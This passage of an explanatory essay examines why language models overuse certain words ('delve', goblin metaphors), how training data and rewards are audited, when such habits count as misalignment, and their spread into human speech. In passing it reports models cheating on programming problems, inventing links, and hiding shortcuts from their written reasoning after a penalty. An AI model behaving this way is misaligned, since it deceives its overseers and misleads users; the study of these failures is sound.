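To test the wording more directly, the researchers rewrote answers so that "not X, but Y" became "Y, not X", and had five reward models score both versions. Among answers where the contrast was correct but unnecessary, three of the reward models preferred the original order in 68–77% of comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth preferred it less strongly, and the fifth preferred the reversed order. Among pairs with the same scores for general quality, the first three still preferred the original in 73–78% of cases. The content hardly differs between the two versions, so these reward models evidently favour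 the form. It is unknown whether the commercial models learned from similar reward models.

Researchers also need to search the fine-tuning examples. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activations that corresponded to sycophancy, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In two of the three model families, the average was similar for fine-tuning and preference data. But there was much more fine-tuning data, and in every family the four datasets that activated the direction most strongly were fine-tuning sets. For an overused word, researchers could count how often it appears. Fine-tuning examples have no rejected answers to serve as a baseline, so researchers would have to compare the examples with the base model's own answers to the same requests.

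Another method does not require choosing features in advance. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining models' internal workings, describes it in the post *Predictive Data Debugging*. The researchers pass preference data through a model before training it on that data, look at which internal concepts the model activates more for chosen than for rejected answers, and predict that DPO will strengthen those concepts. Across the behaviours they examined, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what the model learned.

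They applied this to Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train OLMo 3. One shift they found was a greater willingness to write stories in which characters in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, which nobody would have written a test for. The method might also reveal a favoured word before any user complained about it.

To test the method, Goodfire's researchers planted mentions of goblins in some of the answers. A model trained on the altered data mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, including unrelated ones, and the researchers used the method to trace the habit to the planted examples and reduce it. Goblins are probably easier to detect than a slight preference for "underscores" over "shows", because a model may represent two near-synonyms in almost the same way. So far, the method covers only training on fixed preference pairs, but Goodfire plans to extend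 it to supervised fine-tuning and other kinds of reinforcement learning.

Sun and colleagues used only the preference data and the model's activations to predict how DPO would change the strength of OLMo 3's values, with a rank correlation of 0.74. But most of the change came from the model becoming less inclined to refuse requests. An apparent preference for "nuanced" could similarly be a by-product of a preference for cautious answers. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change the word while keeping the answer equally cautious.

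### Retraining with one ingredient changed

The strongest test is to train the model again without the suspected cause. Goodfire did this with a harmful behaviour that had appeared in OLMo 2 during DPO. Its researchers ranked the preference examples by how likely they were to have caused the behaviour. They either removed the top 30,000 or swapped the preferred and rejected answers in them, and repeated DPO from the fine-tuned checkpoint. They also repeated DPO on the original data for comparison. Without that step, they could have mistaken a chance difference between training runs for an effect of the changed data.

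OLMo's fully open recipe makes it possible to tell the sources apart. In Ai2's account of Goodfire's work on OLMo, the researcher Leon Bergen explained that his team didn't have to guess which part of the pipeline was responsible, because they could change one part and compare the result with the official checkpoints.

An incomplete fix can also be informative. DPO on Dolci taught models to invent links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics. Goodfire's interventions made the invented links less common, but still more common than before DPO. Either the researchers missed some of the relevant examples, or something else in the training encouraged the same behaviour.

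For wording, Peng and colleagues propose a controlled experiment. Researchers would start from the same fine-tuned model, keep the prompts and the amount of training fixed, edit only the preference pairs that contain the construction being studied, and repeat the training several times with different random seeds. For "underscores", they could replace the word with "shows" wherever it appeared in a chosen answer. If the retrained model used "underscores" much less than a model retrained on the original pairs, the preference data would be at least partly responsible. A parallel experiment could edit the fine-tuning examples instead.

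Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for a word that a model came to overuse by accident. Researchers have deliberately planted habits in training data, including bold text, lists and mentions of goblins. This shows that an ingredient can produce a habit, but they would have to train a particular model without the ingredient to show that the model needed it to acquire the habit. A result for OLMo would also be only indirect evidence about ChatGPT, which was trained with different raters, examples and rewards.

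Testing pretraining this way is much harder. Many research groups can repeat DPO on a seven-billion-parameter model, but pretraining OLMo 3's base model took about six trillion tokens. A more realistic experiment would repeat only the last phase of pretraining, with chat-style text removed.

### Why the blame doesn't divide into percentages

Suppose researchers retrained a model in every combination and found these rates for "underscores":

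| Training | Uses per million words |
|---|---|
| Neither the examples nor the preference pairs favour the word | 1 |
| Only the examples favour it | 4 |
| Only the preference pairs favour it | 5 |
| Both favour it | 20 |

The examples multiply the rate by four and the preference pairs multiply it by five. Together they raise it from 1 to 20 uses per million, an increase of 19. Without the examples, the rate would be 5, so they seem responsible for 15 of the 19 added uses, or 79%. Without the preference pairs, it would be 4, so they seem responsible for 16, or 84%. The two shares add up to 163%.

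Counting the stages in order avoids this problem but makes each stage's share depend on the order. Supervised fine-tuning, which comes first, raises the rate from 1 to 4, so it gets 16% of the increase, and preference learning gets the remaining 84%. If developers could reverse the order and still end up at 20, preference learning would get 21% and fine-tuning 79%, even though neither stage itself had changed. A checkpoint study that reports how much each stage adds always uses the order in which the developers happened to train.

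Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they give shares that add up. Here the examples would get ln 4 / ln 20, or 46%, and the preference pairs 54%. But these are shares of a logarithm, not of the occurrences that readers see. They also depend on each factor staying the same whether or not the other is present. If the model never wrote "underscores" without the examples, reinforcement learning on its own answers would have no occurrences to multiply, so its factor would have no fixed value.

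A developer can still ask how far the rate would fall if one ingredient were removed and the others kept. That is the question that matters for deciding what to fix, and it has a definite answer. In this example, removing either ingredient eliminates most of the overuse.

### What each source predicts

The table sets out what we should expect if one source were mainly responsible. Real cases can match several rows.

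| Main source | Base against instruct | Checkpoints | Search of the data | Change that should reduce the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Both overuse it | High before post-training | Common in the relevant kind of pretraining text | Repeating pretraining without that text |
| Fine-tuning examples, including other models' answers | Mainly the instruct model overuses it | Rises at supervised fine-tuning | More common in the examples than in the base model's answers | Editing the examples |
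| Raters' feedback | Mainly the instruct model overuses it | Rises at preference learning | More common in chosen than in rejected answers | Editing or balancing the pairs |
| A designed or automatic reward | Mainly the instruct model overuses it | Rises during reinforcement learning | More common in high-scoring answers to the same task | Removing or changing the reward |
| Decoding | Depends on the settings | No consistent link to a stage | No imbalance needed | Sampling at a temperature of 1, without retraining |

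Only the first column offers much evidence about "delve", and that evidence comes from Llama, although people noticed the overuse in ChatGPT. The comparisons suggest that the overuse began in post-training, and searches of news, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts make simple copying from pretraining text unlikely. The main remaining candidates are the fine-tuning examples and raters' feedback, but the evidence doesn't show which is responsible. The Triangulated Preference Shift is insensitive to such a rare word, and the rating experiments did not show that raters liked it. Only OpenAI could search ChatGPT-3.5's training data.

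*Beyond Via* reports that newer models have stopped using "delve", so a new set of checkpoints might show no overuse to explain. Researchers would do better to choose a word that current open models still overuse and treat the result as an indication of what probably happened with "delve".

The evidence about "goblin" is much better, because OpenAI could examine its own training. Its audit of the Nerdy reward matches the row for a designed reward, and the creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data match the row for fine-tuning examples. Only the retraining test in the last column is missing. Even with that test, OpenAI couldn't fully separate the effect of the reward from that of the reused answers. Some of those answers probably mentioned goblins because of the reward, so removing the reward from the start would have removed them too.

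## When a word preference counts as misalignment

Whether the overuse of "delve" counts as misalignment depends on whose wishes a model should follow. Juzek and Ward (2025) define a model as misaligned for a group when its output doesn't match that group's opinions, values or expectations. The same abstract can therefore suit the raters who helped train the model but annoy the scientist who asked for it.

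Calling an overused word misalignment doesn't mean it is dangerous, because the label covers both minor and serious faults. Juzek and colleagues apply it to sycophancy, which they regard as fairly benign, and to reports that DeepSeek's R1 censored or reframed its answers on political topics, which they regard as a high-stakes failure.

### Misaligned with whom?

Juzek and Ward question whether "misalignment" is the right label. If raters like the overused words, a model that favours those words has learned what its training was designed to teach. It is aligned with its raters, though they may not resemble its readers. Juzek and colleagues raised the same doubt in 2026. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) argue in *Model Misalignment and Language Change* that "misalignment" becomes ambiguous when a bias reflects real human preferences that the intended users don't share.

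A model can also use a word more often than its own raters would like. Participants in the 2025 experiment only slightly preferred the abstracts with more of the overused words, and the results don't suggest that anyone wanted a model to use "secondly" seventeen times as often as its base version does. Someone who likes a word in one abstract may be tired of it by the fifth. Researchers could find out what frequency raters would choose by showing them twenty abstracts together and asking how many should contain the word.

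Users also differ in which words bother them. Some ChatGPT users liked the goblins, and the two readers in the "rather than" study rarely objected to the same uses. No default style can suit everyone, so it matters a lot whether users can get the model to stop using a word they dislike.

The general public has the least say. People who never use a chatbot still read papers and emails that others draft with one, and they may pick up its vocabulary.

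### What OpenAI says it wants

Outsiders can judge a developer's intentions more easily when the developer publishes them. OpenAI publishes its intentions in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announces a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

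An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a section called "Use appropriate style". According to OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, the section gave default guidance on formatting and delivery, aimed at clarity and usability. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version drops much of the detailed style guidance. Users direct the model's work within limits set by OpenAI and the developers of each application. "Care" includes following relevant social and professional norms.

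By this standard, a model that writes "delves" after a user asked it not to is clearly at fault. Without such an instruction, the model has to judge what suits the task. Mentioning a goblin in a message about a contract probably breaks a professional norm, but using "delves" in an abstract doesn't, because scientists used the word before ChatGPT existed. Developers who judge each answer separately will miss this kind of overuse unless they also count words across many answers.

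Training can fail to achieve the aims set out in the Spec. OpenAI says it rewarded creature metaphors "unknowingly", so the goblins departed from the developer's intentions even where users enjoyed them.

### What went wrong in each case

The sources of overuse involve different faults, which call for different corrections.

| Fault | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' tastes differ from users' | Raters may have liked formal vocabulary more than readers do | Recruit raters who resemble the users, or rebalance their judgements |
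| A reward measures the wrong thing | The Nerdy reward favoured creature metaphors | Change the reward |
| A habit spreads beyond the situation that rewarded it | Goblins appeared without the Nerdy prompt | Check for the habit under other prompts during training |
| Nobody corrected an imbalance in the data | Creature words were common in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples | Filter or rebalance the examples |
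| An operator's setting exaggerates a small lead | Greedy decoding can choose "suggest" every time | Change the setting |

Overuse of a single word can involve several faults, and the goblins involved three. Unrepresentative raters and uncorrected data can look alike in a finished model, but raters liked the word only in the first case. Raters who prefer "nuanced" teach the model that preference. If they instead reward accurate answers that happen to contain the word, recruiting different raters might not help.

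A reward can also be correct but incomplete, leaving out something that matters to readers. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this by using reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured records of events into English sentences. In some runs, they deducted points for length. Most records allowed two correct wordings of different lengths, such as a clause with or without "that". People choose between such wordings by context, and are more likely to keep "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

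In every run where Clark and colleagues penalized length but not drift from the original model, the model learned to leave out "that" more than 98% of the time. The sentences were still correct, so the reward gave the model no reason to keep a word that helps readers. The habit also spread to similar constructions that the training hadn't included, such as "sure that" and "so that". Of four unrelated wording choices, only the genitive shifted (the choice between phrases like "the house's roof" and "the roof of the house"), and only when drift wasn't penalized.

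Clark and colleagues suspect that a similar pressure explains the dense prose of recent models, whose training rewards correct mathematics and code whether or not a person can easily follow the text. In the OLMo family, unusual word pairs were more common in the instruct model than in the base model, and more common still in the reasoning model. This pattern fits their theory, but they couldn't examine the training of commercial models.

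### Does the source matter?

On one view, a word preference is a problem only if it makes people worse off, for example by wasting readers' time or leading them to misunderstand a claim. Otherwise it is a matter of style, wherever it came from. On another view, the source matters too, because the process that taught the model a harmless word may also have taught it something harmful that nobody has noticed.

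If two models give identical answers to every possible request, neither is worse to use, even if one learned to mention goblins from a faulty reward and the other from fantasy novels. But in practice nobody can check every request, and a faulty reward is a reason to expect other faults in the answers nobody has examined. The two views therefore differ less on what counts as harm than on how much we can infer about the rest of a model's behaviour from the source of a word preference.

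"Delve" does little harm in any one abstract, but the reason models overuse it might be more worrying. If hurried raters took impressive vocabulary as a sign of competence, they may also have rewarded confident statements without checking them, which would have taught the model to sound right even when it's wrong. But that inference fails if the model learned the word from fine-tuning examples where it was simply common. Nobody has established which explanation is correct, so the overuse of "delve" is a reason to check the model for unearned confidence, but not evidence of it.

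The goblins are the best case for considering where a habit came from. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so judged by its effects, the habit is mostly a matter of taste. But it came from a reward with an unintended side effect, and it spread to conversations where that reward had never applied. OpenAI concludes that models can carry over what they learn from a reward to unrelated situations. The worry is more concrete in Zhao and colleagues' experiment with programming problems, in which the habit that spread from one prompt to others was cheating.

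Even so, OpenAI's search for related habits gives little support to the worry. OpenAI found only mentions of other creatures, and it reported no harmful behavior that the model learned from the Nerdy reward. A faulty reward is a good reason to look for other effects, but the search may find nothing worse.

A word can also become common only because of greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. This setting can turn a slight preference for "suggest" into constant use, and readers find the text just as repetitive as if a reward had caused it. If only the effect on readers matters, the operator should change the setting. The cause gives no further reason for concern, because we learn almost nothing from the overuse about what training taught the model, beyond a slight preference for one verb. Before calling a word in Juzek and colleagues' greedy-decoded rankings a trait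 of the model, researchers should check that the model still overuses it with sampling.

The source also affects which remedies are safe. If a developer stops a model from writing "delves", that fixes the overuse completely, because the text was the whole problem. When the text is only a sign of another problem, removing it doesn't fix that problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty changed what the model disclosed more than what it did, so its written reasoning became a worse guide to its behaviour. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes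 in its reasoning.

An overused word could be a sign of this kind. If "nuanced" became common because a reward favoured evasive answers, banning the word would leave the evasiveness in place and remove a clue to it. Developers who suspect a faulty reward have reason to investigate before suppressing the word. If OpenAI had only filtered creature words out of its data, the Nerdy reward could have kept encouraging other oddities.

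### The cost to readers

The evidence that models' wording makes text harder to read is indirect. Clark and colleagues counted features that earlier psycholinguistic research had linked to slower reading, but they didn't test readers. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test by predicting reading times, and found a very small difference.

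The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 500 news articles in its own words without adding or omitting any facts. It refused four, which left 496 pairs of originals and rewrites. They trained another model on recordings of people's eye movements to predict how long a reader would spend on each word.

| Average per article | Human original | Model's rewrite | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
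| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms | +1.57% |
| Number of words | 511.2 | 496.4 | −2.66% |
| Predicted total time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s | −1.19% |

The rewrites used longer and rarer words, which raised the predicted reading time per word, though the words were easier to predict from context, which partly offset their rarity. The rewrites also used fewer words, so overall a reader would save about a second and a half on a two-minute article. Rewrites that shortened the original more tended to have a larger increase in predicted time per word.

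When Cekini and colleagues tested the predictor on texts with known reading times, its estimate for a text was off by an average of 15 or 16 milliseconds per word, more than four times the gap between the originals and the rewrites. Averaging over 496 pairs can reveal a gap smaller than the error on a single text, but only if the predictor is equally accurate for both kinds of writing. It was trained on newspaper articles, an Agatha Christie novel and encyclopaedia-style texts, so it may be less accurate for a chatbot's prose.

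The study may also have missed the situations where these words burden readers most. Its predictor was trained on the eye movements of native English speakers, and longer, rarer words may slow other readers more. Clark and colleagues found smaller effects in single essays than in long chats and coding sessions, where a user may have to follow an agent's compressed reports for hours. A direct test would have programmers read such reports in both the original and plainer wording, then measure how long they take and how many errors they notice.

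An overused phrase can annoy readers without slowing them down. "Rather than" probably delayed nobody, yet Zamaraeva and colleagues estimated that about half of 2026 papers contained a use of it that would annoy their first reader. Annoyance matters less than misunderstanding, but with so many readers, it is worth some effort to avoid.

### Changes in how people speak

People may also adopt words that a model overuses. This is hard to establish from writing, because the model may have supplied the word. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues therefore studied unscripted speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), and have since extended their work to podcasts up to April 2026. They used software to pick out spontaneous conversation, which left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours.

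To estimate how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT, the researchers compared it with a weighted mix of words that OpenAI's models neither favour nor avoid and whose use had changed in a similar way before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). It rose by about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the education result was less certain (p = 0.06), and fell slightly in sports podcasts.

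The effect extended beyond "delve". Of the 36 words that OpenAI's models favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their estimates, 13 of them clearly, and two clearly declined. At its peak, the typical word in this group was about 50% above its estimate. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis for 28 earlier dates, treating each as ChatGPT's release date, and found no such acceleration. This counts against the idea that speakers were simply continuing an existing trend.

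The rise of "delve" didn't last. By the last six months of the data, it was 15% below its estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample from all categories. The decline began around mid-2024, when the word was becoming notorious and OpenAI was replacing the model that had used it most, so either could explain it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed above their estimates. People may be able to avoid a word once they know it sounds like AI, but this doesn't help them avoid words that nobody talks about.

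An experiment with 496 people showed that a short conversation can change someone's choice of words. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

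Because the synonyms were chosen at random, this is good evidence that the chatbot caused the change. But the test came only minutes after the game, so it can't show how long the change lasted. The synonyms were ordinary words that participants already knew, and picking up "mug" harms nobody. Yakura and colleagues point out that people copy each other's words to a similar degree.

Anderson and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion from a smaller collection of 1,326 podcast episodes (22.1 million words). They compared episodes from before 2022, mostly 2019 to 2021, with episodes from 2023 to 2025. Of 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 20 appeared in the podcasts. Use of these 20 words rose by a weighted average of about 23%, while use of 87 synonyms rose by only about 3%, which could be chance. Five of the 20 words increased significantly, and two, "crucial" and "realm",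 decreased significantly.

Use of "delve" rose by 47%, from 2.93 to 4.30 per million words, but the increase was not statistically significant because the collection contained only about 80 uses of the word. The result is consistent with the larger study, which estimated a similar increase of 44%.

The make-up of the collection is a bigger problem. Anderson and colleagues took equal numbers of episodes from each show before and after 2022, but episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast became longer, and its share of the words grew from 21% to 31%. Some of the change in word use may reflect that podcast's guests and subjects. The increase in "align", one of the five significant increases, may come from more discussion of AI alignment. Anderson and colleagues don't settle on a cause for the overall rise, since the words might have become more common without chatbots.

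Both studies deal with small quantities. In the smaller study, "surpass" had the largest percentage increase, from 1.47 to 3.53 uses per million words, or about one additional use per half a million words of conversation. There is fairly good evidence that models have influenced speech, but neither study shows that the new words made anyone harder to understand. Anderson and colleagues are more concerned about what they call the "seep-in" effect, in which people absorb political or social beliefs from models as they absorb words, but neither study tested beliefs.

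### Dialect and ordinary language change

One objection to the term "misalignment" is that it makes a variety of English sound like a malfunction. Juzek and Ward note that most criticism of words like "delve" has come from the Global North, while many raters live in the Global South. If a word is normal in Nigerian English, a developer who treats it as an error is taking British or American usage as the standard. The label can also hurt people who use the word. Yakura and colleagues warn that listeners may come to associate "delve" with low skill or uncritical use of AI, which could count against a Nigerian scientist who has always used it.

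Defining misalignment for a particular group answers part of this objection. Vocabulary that is misaligned for readers in London may suit readers in Lagos, so calling it misaligned doesn't mean the words are wrong. The dialect explanation also lacks evidence so far. Even if "delves" were more common in some variety of English, that wouldn't show that its speakers use it anywhere near as often as ChatGPT-3.5 did (183 times per million words), so a complaint about that frequency is about the model rather than the dialect.

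But if a developer adjusts its model to suit the average user, the largest or richest groups will have the most influence, and features of smaller varieties of English may disappear. Juzek and Ward suggest recruiting a more diverse group of raters. They also observe that workers in the Global South now influence the language of technology used worldwide, whereas influence used to flow mostly the other way. These workers are often economically insecure, and replacing some of them to match users' tastes could take away this unusual influence. Developers could avoid part of this conflict by letting users choose a variety of English.

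Another objection is that languages have always changed. Anderson and colleagues mention "touch base", "dude" and "awesome", which spread quickly without anyone calling them a malfunction. Models may only have sped up an existing change, since most of the words on the 2024 list were already becoming more common.

One reply is that ordinary language change passes through many speakers, each of whom can ignore a new word, while a few companies' models now talk to hundreds of millions of people. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network in which one speaker never stops using a certain word. The word spread much further when that speaker was a highly connected hub than when it was placed at random, and it reached people who had no direct contact with the hub. The simulation shows how concentration could matter, but not how much it matters for English. The decline of "delve" suggests that people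 can still reject a word. A change in public speech is therefore weak evidence of misalignment unless it does some harm, such as making people easier to misunderstand.

### Criteria for particular cases

Five questions can help to decide whether a particular overused word deserves the label.

The first question is how much the word wastes users' time, annoys them or reduces their trust. You can't judge this from frequency alone, because readers may not notice a very common word and may dislike a rare one.

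The second is whether the model keeps using the word after a user asks it to stop. ChatGPT's em dashes were a clearer failure in this respect than "delve". When Altman announced that ChatGPT would now follow requests to avoid them, he implied that it often hadn't. A researcher can test this easily by requesting a hundred answers with the instruction and a hundred without it, then counting how often the word appears in each set.

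The third is whether the word changes the meaning. "Delves into" and "explores" are close to interchangeable, but saying that a protein plays "a crucial role" in a disease is a stronger claim than saying it plays "a role". In the tests by Juzek and colleagues, "crucial" appeared in about five more windows per hundred in instruct models' text than in human text. Base models overused "significantly" almost as much, and in a biomedical abstract that word often means that a result passed a statistical test. The models were inventing the second halves of abstracts and had no results to report, so the counts show a tendency to use these words, not that the models distorted findings. Researchers could measure distortion by giving models real results and checking whether their summaries overstate them.

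The other two questions are whether the habit has spread beyond the situation that encouraged it, and whether a faulty reward caused it. They matter mainly as evidence about the rest of the model's behaviour. The table applies all five questions to the three test cases.

| Question | "Delve" | Goblins | "Suggest" under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cost users anything? | Little in one abstract, but it may make readers suspect AI | Distracting in serious work, though some users enjoy it | Repetitive text |
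| Does it resist instructions? | Probably not, since ChatGPT-3.5 could write abstracts without it | Unclear, because OpenAI added an instruction to Codex but gave no success rate | Not tested |
| Does it change the meaning? | Rarely | Rarely, though the metaphor can be vague | Sometimes, because "suggest" is weaker than "show" |
| Has it spread? | Unknown, because its origin is unknown | Yes, to answers without the Nerdy prompt | No sign of it, and the excess depends on the setting |
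| Is a faulty reward behind it? | Not established | Very probably | None needed |

These answers shouldn't be combined into a score, because one can matter regardless of the others. A model that ignores a clear request to avoid a word is misaligned with that user, even if the word is harmless and the preference has a benign cause. Using a word that exaggerates medical findings is a serious fault even if raters, users and developers all like how it sounds. The goblins count as misalignment mainly because of how they arose and spread, which is a reason to audit the training but little indication of how much goblins bother anyone. For "delve", it would be most useful to find out whether the training that made the word common also made the model overconfident.
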